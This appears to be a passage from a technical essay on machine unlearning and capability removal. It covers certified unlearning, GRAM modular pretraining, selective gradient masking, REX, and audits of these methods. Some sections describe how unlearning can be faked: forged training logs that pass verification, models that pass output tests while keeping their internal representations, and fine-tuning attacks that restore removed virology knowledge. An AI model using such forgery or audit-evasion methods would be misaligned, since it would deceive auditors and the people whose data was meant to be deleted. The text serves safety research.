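Most certified methods work only for convex losses, which are shaped like a bowl. Take a model with one weight, $w$, and three people who contributed the numbers 2, 4 and 9. Training makes the squared differences between $w$ and these numbers as small as possible, so $w$ ends at their average, 5. Then the third person withdraws, and the loss on the remaining data is

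$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}(w-2)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-4)^2$$

At $w = 5$ the slope of this loss is 4, and its curvature is 2 everywhere. When a loss curves at least this much everywhere, the distance to its minimum is at most the slope divided by the curvature, here 4/2 = 2. Retraining would give $w = 3$, which is 2 away. The developer can calculate this limit without retraining, move the weight, and repeat until the limit is tiny. Adding random noise somewhat larger than the remaining error then hides that error, and the amount of noise determines $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

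The loss of a neural network has many low points. Even the two-weight network that outputs $abx$ reproduces its input perfectly whenever $ab = 1$, for example with $a = 1$ and $b = 1$ or with $a = 5$ and $b = 0.2$. The argument about distance to the bottom no longer works, because a small slope shows only that the weights are near some flat place, and retraining without the third person's data might have led to a different one.

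A few recent methods do have proofs for such networks. One, model clipping, takes noisy training steps while keeping the weights within a fixed limit, then fine-tunes on the retain set. The noise gradually obscures the forgotten data's contribution.

Even a valid proof that data was removed usually assumes exact arithmetic, while the released model is a file of rounded numbers. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a check on the file itself, which gives a guaranteed limit on the distance between the released weights and those that retraining would give, rounding included. This matters when a service handles one deletion after another, because its stored numbers can drift until a model that solves the stored equations perfectly is still too far from the retrained one. The difference between the proof and the check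 resembles the difference between Wegman and Zadeck's theorem and a verified compiler. But the certificates that compare with retraining cover only simple models with convex losses, such as a last layer on top of a frozen network, and they don't cover what the frozen part learned.

### The same weights with and without the data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that examining a model's final weights cannot show whether data was removed, because training with or without that data can produce the same weights.

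Each training step usually adjusts the weights using the average slope of a small batch of examples. In the one-weight model, a batch with the numbers 2 and 8 moves the weight by the same amount as a batch with 4 and 6, because both pairs average 5 and so have the same average slope. If the person who contributed the 8 asks for its removal, the developer could leave the model unchanged and present a training log that lists 4 and 6 in place of 2 and 8. Every step in that log would pass verification, even though the model was trained on the 8.

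Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They proved that suitable replacement batches exist under realistic assumptions and found approximate ones for standard models and datasets. An approximate match can be enough because computers round differently, so anyone checking a log has to tolerate small errors.

If a model counts as unlearned whenever training on the retain set alone could have produced its weights, then it may already count as unlearned before anyone runs an unlearning procedure on it. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, and that an auditor can verify only that a developer ran a particular procedure. The $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ definition fits this view because it compares the distributions of models that two procedures produce, so $\varepsilon$ is not defined for a single set of weights.

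Compiled programs have the same ambiguity, since nobody can tell from the price function's instructions whether a programmer once wrote the discount line. This rarely matters for a program. But if a company trained a model on someone's data without permission, that person may care very much, even if training without the data could have produced the same weights.

*The Measure of Deception* (2025) qualifies the argument by proving that data points that can be used to forge a given step are rare, and that random sampling is extremely unlikely to find one unless somebody has engineered the data. An honest log is therefore unlikely to match a forged one by accident, but the concern is developers who forge on purpose. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes checking the procedure with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets an outsider verify that a computation ran correctly without seeing private data. It includes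 countermeasures against two known ways of forging.

### Audits that can refute a claim

Sarmasarkar and colleagues audit whole unlearning procedures. They repeatedly choose at random which batches of data to include, train a model, unlearn those batches, and guess from the resulting model which batches were included. If the guesses are right more often than a claimed $\varepsilon$ allows, the claim is false. For a small network that classifies photographs, the table shows the smallest $\varepsilon$ that the audit could not rule out with 95 per cent confidence.

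| Method | Proof | Lower limit on $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Model clipping | Valid for this network | About 0 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | None | 79.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | None | 81.5 |
| One-step correction based on curvature | Valid for convex losses only | 142.5 |

The last method came with a certificate that the data was removed, but it performed worst because the network didn't meet the condition in the proof. Similarly, a compiler removed a null-pointer check from the Linux kernel because it relied on an assumption that didn't hold there.

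A low figure from the audit proves much less than a high one. The audit measured only 0.17 for gradient ascent on a small model trained on Shakespeare's plays, although the same method failed badly on photographs. Model clipping stayed near zero even with settings that guaranteed only an $\varepsilon$ of at most 100,000, so either it removes data far better than its proof guarantees or the audit misses a lot. The audit also required training at least a hundred models and running unlearning on each, for every certified method, which a developer who can't afford to retrain a large language model once can't do.

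Audits that need less computation look at one model, and a dishonest provider can prepare for them. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) showed in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* that image classifiers could pass tests of their outputs about 97 per cent of the time while their internal representations stayed unchanged. Their alternative compares the model's internal activations before and after unlearning, and rejected more than 99 per cent of these fakes. A large internal change is still weak evidence of removal, because RMU changes activations drastically and fine-tuning still brought most of the knowledge back.

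For language models, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose that the provider show the user that the unlearned model's probabilities have fallen measurably on the user's data and stayed the same on everyone else's. They judged eleven unlearning methods by this criterion and three others (forgetting, keeping other abilities, and not revealing whose data was deleted), and none met all four.

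Their remedy trains a model to show the required difference and then uses it as a checker. The original model still drafts every reply, and the checker rejects drafts that contain content that was supposed to be forgotten. The system scores well on the audit even though it still runs the model that learned the user's data. This may satisfy users who only want certain text never to appear, but the evidence of deletion comes from a different model than the one the data was supposed to be deleted from.

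### A certificate for a book that taught nothing new

Suppose a publisher asks a developer to remove one book about the Sicilian Defence, and the developer retrains the model without it. The unlearning is exact, with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at zero, but the model still plays the opening as well as before because it learned the same moves from many other books and games. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (Xu and Strohmer, 2025) explains that retraining removes a record's unique contribution and keeps whatever the retained data supports. Retraining therefore gives the publisher everything the certificate promises, but it doesn't help someone who wants a model that can't play the Sicilian.

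Conversely, a model may lose a capability through clumsy fine-tuning and yet fail every certificate of data removal, because its weights still depend on the data in other ways.

To use a certificate against a capability, the developer would have to put everything that teaches the capability into the forget set, which means finding the same documents a filter would have to find. The certificate remains valid even if the search misses some, but the model keeps what it learned from them. If the search finds them all, the certificate shows that the model is nearly indistinguishable from one trained on filtered data, and a model trained that way could still answer questions about a passage in its prompt.

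## Deleting a module built to hold one capability

A filtered model has one fixed set of capabilities. A company that wanted to offer advanced virology to vetted laboratories and withhold it from everyone else would have to train two models. With four sensitive subjects to allow or withhold separately, it would need sixteen models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to approximate all sixteen with a single training run. The method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), gives each sensitive subject its own small set of weights from the start of training. The developer can later delete those weights, which removes the capability if the method has worked. Researchers at AE Studio developed GRAM in collaboration with Anthropic.

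### A core and one module per subject

Every layer of a language model contains a large block of neurons. GRAM keeps this block as part of the core and adds a much smaller block, a module, for each sensitive subject. The layer adds up the outputs of the blocks that are switched on:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}$ is the list of numbers entering the layer, $E_1$ is the core block, and $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules. Each switch $m_i$ is 1 or 0, and the core's switch is always 1. The rest of the model, including its attention heads, also counts as core.

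The training text comes in batches labelled by subject, and the label decides which parts run and which parts learn:

1. On general text, the core runs and learns. In some of these batches a randomly chosen module runs and learns too, which gets the core used to working with or without modules.
2. On virology text, the core and the virology module both run. The module learns from every such batch, but the core learns from only some of them.
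3. After training, the developer deletes the modules for any subjects the model should not have.

In the main experiments, the core learned from about 30 per cent of the specialist batches in the smallest model and about half in a larger one, and was frozen for the rest. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers, instead describes the core as frozen whenever the model reads virology.

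### What a compute ratio of 0.61 means

Roland and colleagues judge a model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. A given difference in loss can mean much more in one subject than in another, so they convert losses into compute ratios. They train an ordinary model on all the data, track its loss on each subject, and fit a curve. If $s(\ell)$ is the number of training steps at which that curve reaches the loss $\ell$, then

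$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{s(\ell_{\text{model}})}{s(\ell_{\text{all data}})}$$

where both losses are the final ones. Suppose the all-data model trains for 10,000 steps, and its loss on stories about deadlines is 1.50 after 6,100 of them. Another model that finishes with a loss of 1.50 on those stories has a compute ratio of 0.61. It predicts them as well as the all-data model did 61 per cent of the way through training.

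This doesn't mean the model has 61 per cent of the knowledge. Loss falls quickly at first and slowly later, so the last 39 per cent of training may improve the predictions only slightly.

The first experiment used a model with 26 million weights and two million children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics had modules, and the other 44 made up the general text. With only the module for alien encounters switched on, the model had a ratio of 0.61 on stories about deadlines, one of the forgotten topics, compared with 0.65 for a model trained without the deadline stories. Both models had a ratio of 0.99 on alien stories.

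In one test story, a boy named Samuel wakes before dawn to a whirring sound outside his home. With the alien module on, GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien in the yard. With the module off, it continued with tiny robots working in the fields. The model still wrote a story because it had learned how stories go from the other topics, which is also why 0.61 is far above zero.

The table gives average compute ratios for this experiment. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a trained model as uncertain as possible about the forget set. The rows for 0 and 100 per cent come from a separate comparison of GRAM's settings.

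| Method | General text | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM, core never learns from specialist batches | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| GRAM, core learns from 30% of them | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| GRAM, core learns from all of them | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

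Freezing the core completely removes the capability most cleanly, but it makes the model worse at everything else. The 30 per cent setting comes close to filtering in every column. The capability that MaxEnt removed came back almost completely after a little fine-tuning.

### Four specialist subjects and larger models

Roland and colleagues then trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The general text included papers in the same format as the specialist ones, so a model couldn't score well on virology just by learning the format.

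Deleting modules again gave results close to filtering, averaged over five combinations of subjects. Filtering needed five training runs to cover these combinations, while GRAM needed one. GRAM could also run with all four modules on, although it had never trained that way, and its virology score was the same as with the virology module alone.

To test recovery, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about 0.5 million tokens from each removed subject, for up to 200 passes, and kept the best result. GRAM resisted recovery about as well as the filtered models, while MaxEnt lost most of its effect. The attack was weak compared with that of O'Brien and colleagues, who used up to 300 million tokens. Roland and colleagues say they were modelling an attacker with limited resources, and they expect even filtered models to recover partly with much more data.

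GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering across seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. As the models grew, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell and fine-tuning restored less. But in a shorter account of the work, Roland and colleagues note that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. They were further behind a model of the same size trained on all the data.

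The fine-tuning test also became easier to pass as the models grew, because larger models trained on far more text while the attack stayed at 0.5 million tokens. That is about a fifth of the virology text in the full training data at 50 million weights, and about one five-hundredth at 5 billion. Some of the growing resistance therefore comes from the fixed size of the attack. The two largest models also had only one run each.

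*Gradient routing* is the general name for sending the updates from chosen data to chosen weights. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since applied it to models with up to 32 billion weights, but it added small removable parts to already trained models.

GRAM's results are all about predicting text, so they don't show whether a model could carry out a virology or hacking task before or after the deletion. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation would survive the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is unsure whether it ever will.

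### When half the labels are missing

GRAM depends on labels, and nobody can label a whole training set correctly. Roland and colleagues therefore removed the labels from half the data and trained models with 400 million weights. Filtering had to treat the unlabelled half as general text, so the filtered model was trained on all the virology in it. GRAM ran and updated the core and every module on unlabelled batches. After deletion, GRAM's average compute ratio on the four subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for filtering. GRAM was slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 against 0.99.

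The likely reason is that training on labelled virology text has already made the virology module good at predicting such text. When the model then trains on an unlabelled virology paper, the module activates strongly and receives much of the update.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, had found direct evidence for this with a related method, selective gradient masking. They trained small models on English and Spanish stories, reserved part of the network for Spanish, and found that unlabelled Spanish text would mainly change that part. Some Spanish still leaked into the rest of the network. In one model's training data, 144 million tokens of Spanish were unlabelled. After the researchers deleted the Spanish part, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1 per cent as many. The leakage was smaller in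 larger models, though the largest had only 64 million weights.

In both experiments, the missing labels were chosen at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of text, such as a dangerous technique described in unusual words. If the labelled examples contain nothing similar, what the model learns from that text may not be stored in the module.

### Reserving part of an ordinary network

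Selective gradient masking adds no modules. Shilov and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer of a model with 254 million weights. They trained it on English Wikipedia and made biology the subject to remove:

- Biology articles ran through the whole network but updated only the reserved part.
- A tenth of the other articles ran with the reserved part switched off, so that the rest learned to manage without it.
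- The remaining articles trained the whole network normally.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. Unlike GRAM in its main experiments, this method never lets labelled biology text update the other weights.

At any given level of general performance, the resulting model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data, even when a strict filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. Reaching the same general performance took about 5 or 6 per cent more computing.

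Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned the models until they predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all the data. This took 92 million tokens with either selective gradient masking or the strict filter, and 85 million with a filter that removed only biology articles. A model that had unlearned biology with RMU needed 13 million.

### Moving knowledge after training

GRAM and selective gradient masking both have to start before the model learns anything, so neither can help a developer whose model is already trained. An earlier approach was to look for the right neurons afterwards. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, gave each neuron $n$ a score:

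$$\text{score}(n) = \frac{\text{average activity on the forget set}}{\text{average activity on the retain set} + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The researchers deleted the 2 per cent of neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the scores and repeated the process. In a model with 6.7 billion weights, pruning that cut its accuracy at predicting computer code by about 80 per cent also cut its accuracy on general text by 20 per cent. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from ordinary text. The researchers suspected that pruning removes a skill more thoroughly than other methods, but they did not test whether retraining would restore the skill.

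Those neurons are gone as completely as a deleted GRAM module. But nothing in training had favored confining the model's coding ability to a few dedicated neurons, so many of the deleted neurons were also used for other tasks.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead try to move the knowledge before deleting anything. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models. In these, each layer has many separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. One of the test models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, has 256 such experts per layer and uses eight at a time. REX has four main steps:

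1. Find the eight experts in each layer that hazardous text uses most compared with general text. Add a copy of each, and weaken the originals.
2. Continue training. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, general text runs through and updates only the old ones, and the router learns to send hazardous text to the new ones.
3. Delete the new experts.
4. Apply RMU lightly to what remains.

Before REX, the model answered 83.2 per cent of WMDP's biology questions correctly. Deleting the new experts reduced this only to 62.9 per cent, so a lot of the knowledge had stayed in the old weights. RMU brought it down to 32.4 per cent. Putting the new experts back into the cleaned model returned the score to 80.8 per cent, which shows that those experts held much of what the rest had lost.

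They then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, leaving out the life-science material:

| Qwen3.5 model | Biology score before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU alone | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| REX, new experts deleted before fine-tuning | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| REX, new experts put back for fine-tuning, then deleted | 32.4% | 42.8% |

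Jin and colleagues emphasise the last row, which is a good result for a developer who wants to fine-tune a model before releasing it. But someone who downloads the public version can't put the missing experts back. The third row is closer to their situation, and in it the score rose by about 30 points without any training on life-science material. Most of that knowledge must still have been in the weights that REX left in place.

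### How far the proof goes

GRAM's switches work like feature flags. In simplified C, a layer with two modules would be:

```c
out = core(in);
if (VIROLOGY) out += virology(in);
if (HACKING)  out += hacking(in);
```

If a programmer fixes VIROLOGY at 0, a compiler can delete the second line and the function it calls, as it did with the holiday discount. Likewise, when the virology module's switch is fixed at 0, the module contributes nothing for any prompt, so deleting its weights can't change what the model does. The developer is doing dead-code elimination, with a proof that covers every input. Anyone can compare the model files from before and after the deletion and see that the module's weights, about 49 million of the model's 800 million, are missing.

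The operator of a hosted service might prefer to keep the module in the file and set the switch separately for each customer. This is like reading HOLIDAY_SALE while the program runs, and the protection then depends on who can change the setting. GRAM's switch can also be set between 0 and 1. Raising it gradually restores the model's ability in the subject by degrees and leaves its performance on general text unchanged.

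However, the proof shows only that deleting the module has the same effect on the model's behavior as switching it off. Whether the model can still do virology depends on the core, which learned from about half of the virology batches. Nobody has proved that the remaining model lacks the capability. The same problem arose with the interpreter, which could still sort without its sorting function.

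One of the methods Roland and colleagues compared with GRAM gives a stronger guarantee on this point. They trained a core on filtered data, froze it, and added a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each specialist subject. Because the core never changes after that, deleting the virology adapter leaves a model that has never trained on text labelled as virology. Any virology text that shaped the remaining weights must have been mislabelled. In the main tests the adapters did about as well as GRAM, but they did worse when several were active at once and could not handle missing labels.

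Like filtering, both methods leave a model that can use information in its prompt. A commenter on Roland and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong argues that removal would still help even if a very capable model could work out dangerous instructions from a large amount of virology in its prompt. The attacker would have to supply that material and pay for the computing, and a company could notice this if it hosted the model, but not if it had released the weights.

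### Skills that share the same knowledge

Clean deletion also requires the capability to be separable. Virology draws on cell biology, genetics and statistics, all of which doctors and students need. Deleting a module that holds only what is specific to viruses leaves most of this shared knowledge in place, but if the module also holds some of the shared knowledge, deleting it makes the model worse at other subjects. A compiler can usually list everything that calls a function, but nobody can list everything in a language model that depends on a piece of knowledge.

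REX shows some of this damage. Biology and health subjects make up 15 per cent of the questions in MMLU but accounted for 57 to 75 per cent of the points the models lost on it. GRAM's results on the children's stories suggest that sharing also has benefits, since the model was better at general text when the core could learn from the specialist stories.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested more directly whether shared structure makes removal harder. They trained six models with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, using selective gradient masking for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of training. The more of training it covered, the more the models' internal representations of biology differed from those of other subjects. This time they left the reserved part in place and used three ordinary methods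 to make every model unlearn biology.

They compared the models once each had become worse at biology by the same amount. With RMU and a form of gradient ascent, the most separated models had lost about a quarter as much general performance as the model trained normally. With the third method, which pushes the weights away from their original values, the normally trained model lost only 1.3 times as much as the most separated ones, and the margins of error overlapped. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the masking may have changed more than how much structure the subjects shared. But the data and the unlearning methods were the same for all six models, so those can't explain the difference.

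Unlearning reduced the model's performance more on articles about medicine, chemistry and the environment than on articles about unrelated subjects, because those three subjects overlap most with biology and the retain set didn't include them. A developer could add such articles to the retain set, but many of them also contain biology.
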